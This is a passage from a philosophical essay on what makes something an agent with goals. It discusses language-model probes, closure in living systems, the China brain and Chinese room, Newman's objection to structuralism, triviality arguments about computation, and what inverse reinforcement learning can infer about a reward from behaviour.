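We may learn more from it if we add a limit on size. Suppose there are twenty doors, and each goal assigns every door a whole number from 0 to 99. That makes 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ goals, far too many to store a choice for each. But anyone who knows the twenty probabilities can work out the right choice for any goal. A small robot that handles all these goals must therefore use something much shorter than a list, and a set of probabilities is the natural candidate. Proving that it must use something of this kind would require a solution to the agent structure problem.

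### Probes inside language models

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a small program trained to predict a fact from that activity. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a language model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board, but probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. There are far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them.

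A successful probe doesn't by itself rule out a lookup table. Each entry in an Othello table corresponds to one sequence of moves, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from the entry's number. In that case, the probe would be doing all the computation needed to reconstruct the board. Millière and Buckner (2026) make the similar point in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that probes can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the model's internal activity and see what happens to the output. For example, when Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about whether nouns were singular or plural, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

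Other evidence counts against the idea that language models are giant tables. Millière and Buckner cite studies from 2025 which found that the models can memorise only a limited amount of text and that they write passages that don't occur in their training data. In another 2025 study, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on sentences in which the verb stood next to its subject. The models still chose the right verb when many words came between the two.

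Goldstein and Levinstein use such findings to argue that language models have real internal representations. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and think that language models satisfy all of them. The internal states should carry information about the world, help to cause the system's behaviour, and combine in patterns that we recognise as reasoning. Their structure should match the structure of what they represent, and they should have arisen through a process of selection, such as evolution or training. Each condition relates the internal states to the world, the system's output, other internal states or the past, so the argument concerns what is inside the system but still defines representation by relations.

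Finding a representation inside a system doesn't settle whether the system has a particular belief or goal. Suppose a probe finds a state that corresponds to "there is a black disc on D3". The system may take this to be true, be trying to bring it about, or just be considering what would follow. To decide between these, we have to know what the state does. Chalmers has proposed a research programme called propositional interpretability, which would describe a system's internal workings in terms of attitudes such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that chatbots have representations but leave open whether their dispositions to act are stable enough for them to count as having desires. Arghal and colleagues combined evidence from inside a model with evidence from its behaviour. The map they extracted from the model as it moved through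 a grid helped explain some of its wrong moves, but they could interpret those moves only because they had given the model a goal themselves.

### Parts that make one another

Some theorists of biology care less about how a system processes information than about whether it makes and maintains itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that stable behaviour is too weak a test, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show it. These systems differ in where their norms come from. A designer or user decides what a thermostat is for, whereas the parts of a living cell have functions because they help maintain the organisation that makes those parts possible.

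The key idea is closure. A cell takes in matter and energy from outside, but it makes its own enzymes, membranes and other components that control its chemistry. In a simple example, catalyst A makes B, B makes C and C makes A, all from materials that the surroundings supply. Each catalyst gradually breaks down, so if any one stops working, the others will eventually disappear too.

López-Díaz and Gershenson build four notions on this idea. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the components that control its processes, and goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable. It is an agent if it also adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. An open-ended system goes further and can rebuild the terms on which it will stay viable in future. López-Díaz and Gershenson group the definition of Barandiaran and colleagues with those that rely only on goal-directedness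 or self-stabilisation. This seems unfair, since that definition also requires an agent's norms to come from its self-maintenance.

These accounts also consist of relations, although they may seem to make life itself essential to agency. A map of the three catalysts has three dots and three arrows. Three robots would have the same map if each could build only the next, wore out in time and used whatever materials it could find. López-Díaz and Gershenson compare organisations by which relations they keep, and apply their framework to artificial systems as well as cells.

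The definition still depends on matter through the terms it takes as given. The arrows mean "makes", and the catalysts have to be things that really break down. A computer simulation of the three catalysts has the same map, but the simulated C doesn't make anything that keeps the computer running. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a closure diagram alone doesn't show that a physical system is organised that way, and that this has to be established by experiment. So a self-maintaining system must be made of some material, but the definition doesn't require any particular one.

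Closure and Block's richness are independent. A chess program may plan many moves ahead without making any of its own parts. A robot that consulted a lookup table could in principle find fuel and replace its worn parts, including the table. Anyone who says that "the inside" matters to agency therefore needs to say which kind of organisation they mean.

### A nation on the telephone

Block's best-known example instead tests whether the right inner organisation is enough for a mind. In *The China Brain*, he imagines that the government of China agrees to run a human mind for an hour and assigns its citizens to the task. They follow a complete list of instructions for that mind, each of the form "if the system is in state 5 and receives input 12, go to state 9 and produce output 40". In the passage that Pautz and Stoljar quote in *Introduction*, two-way radios connect the people to one another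 and to an artificial body, and satellites display letters that everyone can see. The whole system could be functionally equivalent to you. If it has no mind, the right inner organisation isn't enough, at least at this level of detail, and something about the parts that realise it must matter.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson suspect that the example misleads us because it is so large. A microbe-sized creature drifting through a human brain would see only separate things exchanging simple signals, and it might conclude that no intelligence was present. Block answered a similar objection from William Lycan by replacing the crowd with one person who carries out all the instructions.

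Block's doubt, however, was about whether the nation has "qualitative states", such as the way pain feels. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson note that some philosophers who use the example grant that the system has beliefs and desires, since its body moves in an informed and purposeful way, and deny only that it feels anything. Block later wrote that some systems run by little people inside them are intelligent. In his view, their intelligence depends on whether the causal relations among their states match those among ours.

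In a small version of the case, three clerks control the charger robot. One writes down where the light last appeared, another raises a flag when the battery is low, and the third steers by the note and the flag. None of them knows that there is a robot. The note and the flag fill the roles of belief and goal, as the register and the one-bit flag did before, and it still seems natural to say that the robot is trying to reach its charger. The example gives us no reason to think that goals require electronics or neurons.

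### Searle's room

In the philosopher John Searle's example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside send in stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the characters and choose others to send back. His answers make sense to a Chinese reader, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by formal rules isn't enough for understanding.

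A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson accept this only after changing the example. The original room responds only to words, not to the things they stand for, so it can't know what the Chinese word for "book" means. They therefore connect the room to a robot that walks about and speaks like a Cantonese woman, whom they call Lin. Lin may believe that she is entering Kowloon while the man, who is in Dallas, has never heard of the place. They think this system does understand Chinese. If they are right, the original room failed to understand Chinese because it lacked relations to the world, not because of what it was made of.

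The room is only indirectly relevant to goals, because it answers questions about stories and shows little sign of wanting anything. Its lack of understanding therefore doesn't tell us much about agents in general, but it does matter for goals whose content an agent has to understand. For example, one might doubt that a system can want to keep a promise if it doesn't understand what a promise is. By contrast, a bacterium that swims towards food presumably doesn't understand anything.

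### If wanting requires feeling

Some people think that intrinsic nature matters. When a Google engineer said in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient, Block replied that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Pelczar reads him as saying that the biology contributes something beyond the role it plays. Pelczar attributes a different view to Cao, that only biological material can perform the functions a mind requires. A definition by roles could still be correct on Cao's view, since the material matters as a means of performing those functions, but it would be incomplete on the view Pelczar attributes to Block.

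Block's remark was about sentience, and extending it to goals requires a further premise, that nothing can want anything unless it can feel. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a related view, that representing the world depends on conscious experience, but set it aside because it is hard to say whether a machine could meet that condition. Someone who accepts such a premise will think the clerks' robot only seems to seek its charger. The dispute is then no longer about agency in particular, and no experiment with corridors, probes or lookup tables will settle it.

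## Whether purely formal definitions say anything

In the diagram of the three catalysts, the arrows mean "makes". Most other definitions of an agent also take some terms as given, such as "causes", "input" or "part". If someone defined "agent" as Hilbert defined his points and lines, leaving every term blank except the logical words, the definition would exclude almost nothing, for a reason that the mathematician Max Newman discovered in 1928.

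### Three stones in order

Newman was responding to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell thought that we know what our own perceptions are like but know only the structure of whatever causes them. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman objected that this would leave us knowing hardly anything about those causes. To say that the world has a certain structure is to say that some relation among its parts has that structure. If we know nothing else about the relation, we could have been sure in advance that such a relation exists, provided the world has enough parts.

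We can prove that some relation puts three stones in order, with one first, one second and one last, without examining the stones. Suppose they are a piece of granite, a flint and a lump of chalk. Among three people, Tom is the tallest, then Uma, then Vic. We match Tom with the granite, Uma with the flint and Vic with the chalk, and we say that one stone stands in relation S to another when its person is taller than the other's. S holds for the pairs (granite, flint), (flint, chalk) and (granite, chalk). It therefore has the same structure as "taller than", and it puts the stones in order.

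The same method works for any relation R and any one-to-one matching f of its members with members of another collection. We define

S = {(f(x), f(y)) : x R y}

so that f(x) S f(y) holds exactly when x R y does, which is what an isomorphism requires. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives the general proof, which also covers relations among more than two things. If the second collection is larger than the first, the structure appears in one part of it and the remaining members are left over.

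The definition of an ordering has content, because it excludes most relations. Three stones form nine pairs, if we count each stone paired with itself and treat (granite, flint) and (flint, granite) as different. There are therefore 2⁹ = 512 possible two-place relations on the stones, and only six of them put all three in order. The claim that "heavier than" puts them in order may be false, because two of the stones may weigh the same. The claim becomes trivial only if "heavier than" is replaced with "some relation or other".

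Now we can try the same with a definition of belief, goal and action. If "causes" is a blank too, a very short version is:

There are an X, a Y, a Z and a relation C such that X and Y together have relation C to Z, but neither has it alone.

Suppose a theory says that a belief and a goal together cause an action. If its terms are replaced with variables, it says only that some X and Y together stand in some relation C to some Z. Three stones can satisfy this. If X is a piece of granite, Y a piece of flint and Z a piece of chalk, C can be the relation that holds between the granite and flint together and the chalk, and in no other case. By this definition, the granite is a belief, the flint is a goal and the chalk is an action. Similarly, if psychologists described a million mental states and all the connections between them, a million grains of sand would satisfy their theory once its terms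 were replaced with variables.

Lewis's demand for a unique realiser doesn't help, because we can give the three roles to the three stones in six different ways. By his rule, "belief", "goal" and "action" would name nothing. His theory of the mind avoids the problem because it keeps the word "causes", and the granite and the flint don't cause the chalk.

The only claim left is about how many things there are. Russell remarked that even this is not quite trivial if the world contains only finitely many things. But it is a poor test for agents, because nearly everything has a great many parts, and we can also count groups of parts. Even the three stones form seven groups if we count each stone alone, each pair, and all three together.

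### Real and important relations

S is only a list of pairs that we made up. Newman called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he considered whether we could insist on a real one. But real relations are almost as easy to find. If we can tell the stones apart, we can chalk the letters A, B and C on them, and "has an earlier letter than" is then a real relation that holds for the same pairs as S. Two descriptions can cover the same cases and still differ in meaning. One of Quine's examples, which *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism* (Frigg and Votsis, 2011) repeats, is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney".

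We could ask for an important relation instead, but we cannot compare the importance of these relations if we know only their structure. We would have to treat importance as a basic quality that nobody can analyse, which Newman thought absurd.

Rudolf Carnap proposed something very similar in the same year. He wanted to define every term of science in purely logical vocabulary, but he saw that swapping around the things a relation connects usually produces other relations with the same structure. He therefore limited his definitions to "founded" relations, which roughly means relations that correspond to something natural that we can experience. He then suggested that "founded" might count as a basic term of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, side with Newman and call it absurd to treat a definition containing this word as purely logical.

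Russell conceded the point at once in a letter to Newman, calling his own claim "either false or trivial" and saying he hadn't really meant it. He had always assumed that some relations we perceive, such as overlapping in space and time, also connect our perceptions with things we don't perceive. Pashby (2015), in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, argues that Russell could already avoid the problem because he held that we perceive some relations. The letter's text is disputed, since according to *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018) the printed version is missing a crucial "not".

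### Keeping the words for what we observe

Philosophers paid Newman's paper little attention until 1985, when Demopoulos and Friedman applied its argument to Ramsey sentences that keep a theory's terms for observable things. They concluded that keeping those terms adds little. If the theory is consistent and everything it implies about observable things is true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, as long as there are enough unobserved things.

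Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, turned this into an exact theorem. A model of a theory is a collection of things, with relations among them, that makes the theory true. Ketland calls a model empirically correct if its observable part has the same structure as the observable part of the world. He proved that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has an empirically correct model with as many unobservable things as there really are.

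If the Ramsey sentence is true, there are relations that satisfy it, and the real world with those relations added is such a model. To prove the converse, we take such a model, match its members with the real things, and carry its relations across, as we carried "taller than" from the people to the stones.

We can apply this to the charger robot, keeping only "light", "battery" and "drives to" as given terms. On Monday the light appears in the hall, the battery runs low and the robot drives to the hall. On Tuesday the same happens in the kitchen. We pick three specks of dust inside the casing and let one be the belief that the charger is in the hall, another the belief that it is in the kitchen, and the third the goal of charging. We then let "causes" stand for whatever relation links each light to the right speck and the specks to the right journey. The theory comes out true, even though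 the dust has no effect on what the robot does.

If the robot had seen the light in the hall and driven to the kitchen, no choice of specks would have made the theory true. So the Ramsey sentence does exclude some cases, but only on the basis of behaviour. If inputs and outputs are the only given terms, the result is little more than a definition by behaviour, however many inner states the theory mentions. That definition covers only actual behaviour, because the theory has no given term for what the robot would have done.

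Ketland also found a small mistake in Demopoulos and Friedman's account, though correcting it makes little difference in practice. His point can be shown with an endless series of observations and a theory about some hidden property F. The theory implies that the first observation lacks F, that the second lacks it, and so on through the series, but also that some observation has F. Any finite part of this theory can be true, so the theory is consistent, and it implies nothing false about what we observe. But no way of assigning F to the real observations makes the whole theory true, so its Ramsey sentence is false even though the theory passes Demopoulos and Friedman's test. Ketland's own example comes from the theory of truth, and he thought that a real case would presumably depend on whether there are infinitely many observable things.

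In a later blog post, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), Ketland complained that even some experts misstate the result. They report that a Ramsey sentence is only a claim about how many things there are. That is true when every term is replaced with a blank, but when the observational terms remain, only what the sentence adds to the observations is a claim about how many things there are.

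The result is awkward for structural realists, who believe that successful theories get the structure of the world right even when they are wrong about what it contains. For example, chemists who believed in phlogiston already grouped burning with breathing, as did later chemists, who explained both by oxygen (*Structural Realism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007). If Ramsey sentences express everything structural realists believe about unobserved things, then structural realists believe hardly more than someone who trusts a theory only about what we can observe.

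### Knowing the shape of a given relation

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, thinks the dispute can be read in two ways. If Russell means that our knowledge consists of a sentence in which every nonlogical term is a blank, then we know only how many things there are. If he means that our knowledge picks out one structure, up to isomorphism, then we know how things are related without knowing which things they are. Lutz considers this second kind of knowledge far from trivial, and on this reading Newman's objection merely expresses structural realism.

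The difference matters for machines. Suppose an engineer traces a machine's wires and draws the parts and wires as unlabeled dots and lines. We can't tell from the drawing what the parts are or what the wires carry, but we learn something, because the wires could have run differently. We learn it only because the engineer chose the relation "joined by a wire" before drawing. If the drawing meant only that some relation among the parts has this shape, it would be correct for any machine with enough parts. Someone defining "agent" can therefore use Lutz's second reading, but only if something besides structure first determines which relations the definition is about.

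Votsis defends Russell in a similar way. The sum of 133 and 123 is 256 by arithmetic alone, but a person who counts 133 things in one heap and 123 in another still learns something about the heaps. Similarly, he argues that set theory guarantees that every structure is available, but scientists discover which structures occur among the things we observe and infer that the hidden causes share them. He accepts that this leaves many possible interpretations of the hidden relations, and he doubts that anyone can do better. This is a reasonable defence of structural knowledge but not of purely formal definitions, since it relies on observation to select the structure.

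### Walls that run programs

A version of the same difficulty arises in the philosophy of mind, where many think that having a mind is a matter of carrying out the right computation. In *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, Schweizer (2019) uses the name "simple mapping account" for the view that a physical thing carries out a computation if we can match its states to the computation's states so that the two change in step.

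In 1988 Hilary Putnam proved that, on this account, every open physical system carries out every finite-state machine that has no inputs. A finite-state machine is an abstract device with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. One such machine alternates between "heating" and "idle" every minute. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, in four minutes. If we define "heating" as being in r₁ or r₃ and "idle" as being in r₂ or r₄, then for those four minutes the rock alternates between heating and idle exactly as the machine does.

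John Searle claimed that the molecules in his wall could count as running WordStar, an early word-processing program. He gave no proof, but Jack Copeland later supplied one and remarked that it is essentially Newman's argument in another notation. The proof groups physical states to fit the required program, much as Newman chose a relation to fit the required structure. The theorem that every system can be interpreted as an agent is similar, though it at least takes inputs and outputs as given.

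Chalmers replied that the states must match in what the system would do in other conditions, as well as in what it actually does. If a cloud had covered the sun after the first minute, the rock might never have reached r₂, but a machine in the heating state always becomes idle next.

That requirement isn't enough by itself, because a stopwatch that only counts time can meet it. The stopwatch needs a dial with one setting for each state of some machine without inputs. We match each combination of dial setting and elapsed time with the state the machine would reach if it started in the state on the dial and ran for that long. The stopwatch's next combination then reliably matches the machine's next state, and it would have done so with any other dial setting.

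Chalmers also required the match to hold part by part, which deals with the stopwatch case. In the thermostat with the chip program, we can change only the lower threshold, from 19 degrees to 15. If the heater is off and the room is at 17 degrees, the program will now leave the heater off instead of switching it on. Anyone who claims that a wall runs the same program has to point to the piece of wall that holds the threshold, and changing that piece has to have the same effect. The reply works, but only because it gives "causes" and "part" fixed meanings.

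Schweizer accepts that the wall runs the program. By the simple mapping account, a bucket of water can also carry out the same computation as a human brain, but it follows that the bucket has a mind only if carrying out the right computation is sufficient for having one, and Schweizer rejects that assumption. He notes that such mappings don't trouble electrical engineers, and argues that a science of the mind should start from things that need explaining, like learning a language, making plans and playing games by rules, none of which a bucket does. If Schweizer is right, having a mind can't be defined as running a particular program. The definition must also mention what the system does in the world, which again requires given terms.

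### What each repair takes as given

Chalmers's reply depends on what a system would do. In *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, Koons and Pruss argue that no definition of a mental role should depend on this. The simplest kind of definition they criticize uses the logician's "if", which makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. Such a definition implies that the moon has a human mind, because the moon never receives the relevant inputs.

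"Would" works better, but it also fails. In one of their examples, a person wears a bomb that would explode if she received a certain input while in a certain mental state, which never happens. Because of the bomb, it is false that she would respond normally to that input in that state, yet she still has a mind. Now suppose someone fits the charger robot with a fuse that would destroy it if the light ever appeared in the cellar. The light never appears there, and the robot finds its charger every day as before. Yet the theory's first sentence, that light at any place would cause a belief about that place, is no longer true of the robot. Excluding outside interference doesn't solve the problem, because a disease or an internal fault could have the same effect.

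Koons and Pruss therefore define mental roles by causal powers. A state can have the power to produce a certain effect even if something would prevent it from doing so. They understand powers as Aristotle did, as belonging to a thing's nature and determining what it is supposed to do. They reject two other sources for this "supposed to":

- The intentions of a thing's makers can explain what a hammer is for, but they can't explain all minds, since the makers have minds too.
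- Natural selection would give the wrong result for the first animal with the right kind of brain. Its brain would have no function yet, so only its descendants would have minds.

For the charger robot, we could rely on its makers' intentions, but a general definition of "agent" would be circular if it mentioned intentions. Powers raise a related problem, because Koons and Pruss allow that one might prefer to call them tendencies or "striving", and defining "goal" by striving comes close to assuming what the definition should explain.

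In papers from the 1980s, Lewis answered that some properties and relations are more natural than others. Mass and electric charge are perfectly natural, and the longer the definition another property needs in terms of perfectly natural ones, the less natural it is. When several interpretations fit what we say, our words refer to the more natural candidates. This favours "heavier than" over S, and the robot's flag over a speck of dust with an invented connection to the wheels. Lewis's answer resembles Carnap's proposal, but Lewis took naturalness to be a feature of the world, so the objection that naturalness isn't part of logic doesn't affect him. "Natural" is then a given term, and people who doubt that such distinctions exist in nature will not accept it.

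Some philosophers have tried to avoid that term by adding "it is physically necessary that" to the theory. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this works only if we also restrict which relations count. Necessary connections are easy to find among invented properties. For example, everything that is a stone is necessarily either a stone or a teapot.

Observation helps more if it supplies relations that also hold among unobserved things, as Russell intended. In Ketland's theorem, every relation between observable and unobservable things is a blank. If we instead keep the meanings of "inside" and "earlier than", the robot's belief has to be inside the robot and has to begin after the light appears. This rules out stones in another room, but may not rule out the specks of dust. Demopoulos and Friedman complain that Russell never explained how we come to know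 that such relations hold among things we don't perceive, though this is less of a problem for an engineer who can open the robot.

Simplicity is another possible filter. Millhouse's test excludes Searle's wall, because a program that read WordStar off it would have to contain a list about as long as the run. But the length of a description depends on the language. If a language had a single word for "r₁ or r₃", the rock's heating program would be easy to describe in it. The choice of language matters little for a long run, because a dictionary between two languages has a fixed length, but for three stones or four minutes of a warming rock, the dictionary may be longer than everything we want to describe. A simplicity test therefore takes a language, including its words for physical states, as its given term.

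### The Yoneda lemma

A result from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies things through the relations between them, can look like a way to do without given terms. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow ends where another begins, the two combine into a single arrow, and each object has an identity arrow to itself that changes nothing when combined with others. The Yoneda lemma implies that an object's arrows determine it up to isomorphism. In symbols,

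if Arr(X, A) ≅ Arr(X, B) for every object X, then A ≅ B

where Arr(X, A) is the collection of arrows from X to A, and the matching between the two collections has to respect the way arrows combine. The same holds for arrows that lead out of A and B.

The whole numbers from 1 upwards are an example, with one arrow from m to n whenever m divides n. The arrows into 12 come from 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and no other number has exactly these divisors. If n has the same divisors as 12, then 12 divides n, because 12 divides itself, and n divides 12, because n divides itself. Two positive numbers that divide each other are equal, so n is 12. The general proof also starts from the identity arrows. The matching turns the identity arrow of A into an arrow from A to B, and that of B into an arrow from B to A, and these two arrows undo each other.

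The lemma applies only after someone has chosen the category, so it doesn't show that a thing is nothing more than its relations to everything else. If we draw exactly one arrow from every number to every number, all the numbers become isomorphic, and the arrows no longer distinguish 12 from 7.

Whether two collections are isomorphic depends on the category we choose. In the category whose objects are sets and whose arrows are functions, any three stones are isomorphic to any three people, because only the number of members matters, as in Newman's argument. If we instead choose ordered sets as objects and order-preserving functions as arrows, three stones ordered by weight are isomorphic to three people ordered by height, but not to the same stones without an order.

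Researchers who build categories for causal models and AI agents choose the objects and arrows at the start. In *Topos Causal Models* (Mahadevan, 2025), the objects are models in which functions determine some variables from others, and the arrows include interventions. *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) describes the language models behind AI agents as sets of labelled steps in an order of execution, with arrows that preserve the order and rename the labels consistently. The lemma holds in any category, but it doesn't determine which physical events are the variables or the steps.

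It also doesn't determine when two agents are the same. For example, whether the lookup-table thermostat is isomorphic to the chip program depends on whether the arrows we choose preserve only input-output behaviour or also the connections between parts.

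## Whether behaviour fixes which goal a system has

Newman's objection no longer applies once someone has chosen which physical events count as inputs and outputs. But even after we have made that choice, agreed that a system is an agent, and learned how it would act in every situation, we may still not know what its goal is. A mouse that always turns right may be going towards the cheese on the right or away from the cat on the left.

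Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000) proposed early methods for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, partly to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. The main difficulty, which they called "degeneracy", is that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour.

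In the usual setting, an agent moves between states, and each action leads to a new state with a known probability. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

One reward function fits everything. A reward that is always zero makes every policy optimal, just as the doom environment did. Ng and Russell's test for whether a reward R fits a policy π shows the same thing in symbols:

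(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows π. P_π and P_a give the chances of reaching each state by following π or by taking action a. The test therefore requires that no single change of action would increase the expected total reward. If R is zero, the left side is zero, so R passes. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that observing the agent in more environments adds more inequalities of this kind, and zero satisfies them all.

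Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. That rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, but the preference for wide margins comes from the observer, not the behaviour. Amin and Singh require a method to work only for agents that prefer some outcomes to others. This seems fair here, since we have already granted that the system is an agent.

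### Scaling and shaping

The units of a reward function are arbitrary, like those of a utility function, so multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change what an agent should do. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change it either.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a less obvious change, called potential-based shaping. We pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, its potential, and replace R with

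R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in s′.

Suppose a robot is always either at its charger or in the hall, and each minute it can stay or move. The reward function R gives it 1 for every minute that ends at the charger. Let the discount factor γ be ½, and let the potential be 4 at the charger and 0 in the hall.

| What the robot does | R | What shaping adds | R′ |
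| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at the charger | 1 | ½ × 4 − 4 = −2 | −1 |
| Leaves the charger | 0 | ½ × 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 |
| Goes to the charger | 1 | ½ × 4 − 0 = 2 | 3 |
| Stays in the hall | 0 | ½ × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

R describes a robot that likes being at its charger. R′ seems to describe one that enjoys arriving there, dislikes every minute of its stay and dislikes leaving even more. Yet both robots go to the charger and stay there. A robot that starts at the charger and stays forever gets 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 under R and −2 under R′. If it leaves and never returns, it gets 0 under R and −4 under R′, so staying is better by 2 in both cases.

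This works for any path because almost all the added terms cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every total changes by an amount that depends only on the agent's starting state, which the agent can't change. This holds however actions lead to new states, so the two robots would also agree if the floor were slippery or the door sometimes stuck. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, apart from scaling, shaping is the only change that is safe in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping is still the only safe addition when we have certain kinds of knowledge about the environment.

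### What mistakes reveal

In a single environment, an optimal policy leaves much more about the reward undetermined than scaling and shaping. It shows which action is best in each state but not by how much, so the robot may prefer its charger slightly or enormously. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole set of rewards that fit. We can assign any total value to each state, as long as the best actions achieve exactly that value and all others achieve less.

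An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goal than a perfect agent, if it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Skalse and colleagues found the same for a judge who compares pairs of histories. If the judge errs in this way, the error rate shows how much better one history is than the other, whereas a perfect judge's choices show only which is better.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what such an agent's behaviour reveals. They assumed that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's total value and λ says how random the agent is. This resembles the predicted policies behind maximum entropy goal-directedness. They proved that for any policy π that gives every action some chance, and any function v we like, exactly one reward function makes π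 the agent's policy and v(s) the value of each state:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and T gives their probabilities. Since v is arbitrary, one number per state remains unknown. The robot has two actions in each of two places, so its reward function has four numbers. Its policy supplies only two, because the chances of staying and moving add up to 1 in each place. Behaviour shows how much better one action is than another overall, but not whether the advantage comes now or later.

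More data of the same kind would not settle which goal a system has. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour fixes the reward only up to shaping "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result that also covers continuous states and actions, and adds that the rewards for anything the agent never does or encounters can be changed freely.

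Assumptions about the reward can narrow the set. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on the reward having a simple structure, in terms of its sparsity and rank. The lecture note covers rewards that depend only on the current state. Behaviour determines such a reward up to a constant, provided the agent's actions differ enough in where they lead.

Suppose the robot's reward depends only on where it is, and that wherever it is now, it chooses to be at the charger next with a probability of 80 per cent. The odds of 4 to 1 must equal exp(γD/λ), where D is the difference in value between the two places. If λ is 1 and γ is ½, D is 2 ln 4, or about 2.8. The robot has the same options in both places, so the reward for a minute at the charger must also be about 2.8 higher than for a minute in the hall. If the robot's wheels were locked, we could not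 infer this difference from its choices.

The answer depends on the assumptions. If λ were 2, the difference would be 5.5. Assuming that only the robot's location matters also rules out the possibility that it likes arriving, which is how R′ differed from R.

### Observing the agent elsewhere

Amin and Singh divide uncertainty about an agent's rewards into two kinds. Representational ambiguity includes the choice of units, and no experiment can remove it. Experimental ambiguity arises because we haven't yet observed the agent in the right environment.

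In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may want only x, or it may also value square y, which lies on one of the shortest routes. We can move the walls to find out. In one of the new mazes, the agent goes to y if that takes at most 4 steps and x is at least 11 steps away, so it must value y too.

An experimenter with complete control over the environment can learn much more about a system's goal. Suppose a robot likes the charger best and the cellar least of all the places it could be. We let it choose between staying in the hall for ever and a gamble that sends it permanently to the charger or the cellar. If it is indifferent when the chance of the charger is 70 per cent, the hall is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (cellar) to 1 (charger). Each trial halves the range of possible values, and we can test every place at once. Once we have found the best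 and worst places, ten trials are therefore enough to measure all the others to within a thousandth.

Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. With one maze, even the best method they tried typically misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5, when the highest reward was 10.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the observer another tool, a known reward added to the agent's own. For example, suppose we penalise the robot for each minute it spends in the hall and let it leave for a place worth zero. If it stays when the penalty is 2 and leaves when the penalty is 3, a minute in the hall is worth between 2 and 3 to it. The penalty sets the units, so only an added constant remains unknown. We can even detect the zero reward, because a robot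 with no preferences of its own would respond only to the penalties. But the method requires the agent to choose optimally and to care about the penalties exactly as much as we suppose, so we must already know part of its goal.

An observer who can't choose the tasks may never find the reward, since the same task might come up every day. Amin and colleagues prove that a helper acting on the agent's behalf can still limit the number of serious mistakes it makes, provided the agent shows it the right behaviour after each one. The helper can therefore learn to do what the agent wants in the tasks that arise without learning exactly what the agent's goal is.

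Observing an agent in sufficiently different environments also fixes its reward up to a constant, if the agent errs in the way Cao and colleagues assume. The observer must know λ, γ and how each environment works, and the reward must stay the same across environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that we can sometimes predict behaviour in a new environment without fully identifying the reward. This requires the transition probabilities of the observed environments to be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted combination of the others.

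*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends the problem to games, where each player's best policy depends on what the other does. Its aim is to find a reward that leads a player to respond to its opponent in roughly the right way, rather than the exact reward. Even such a reward may be impossible to find from a single fixed pair of policies.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

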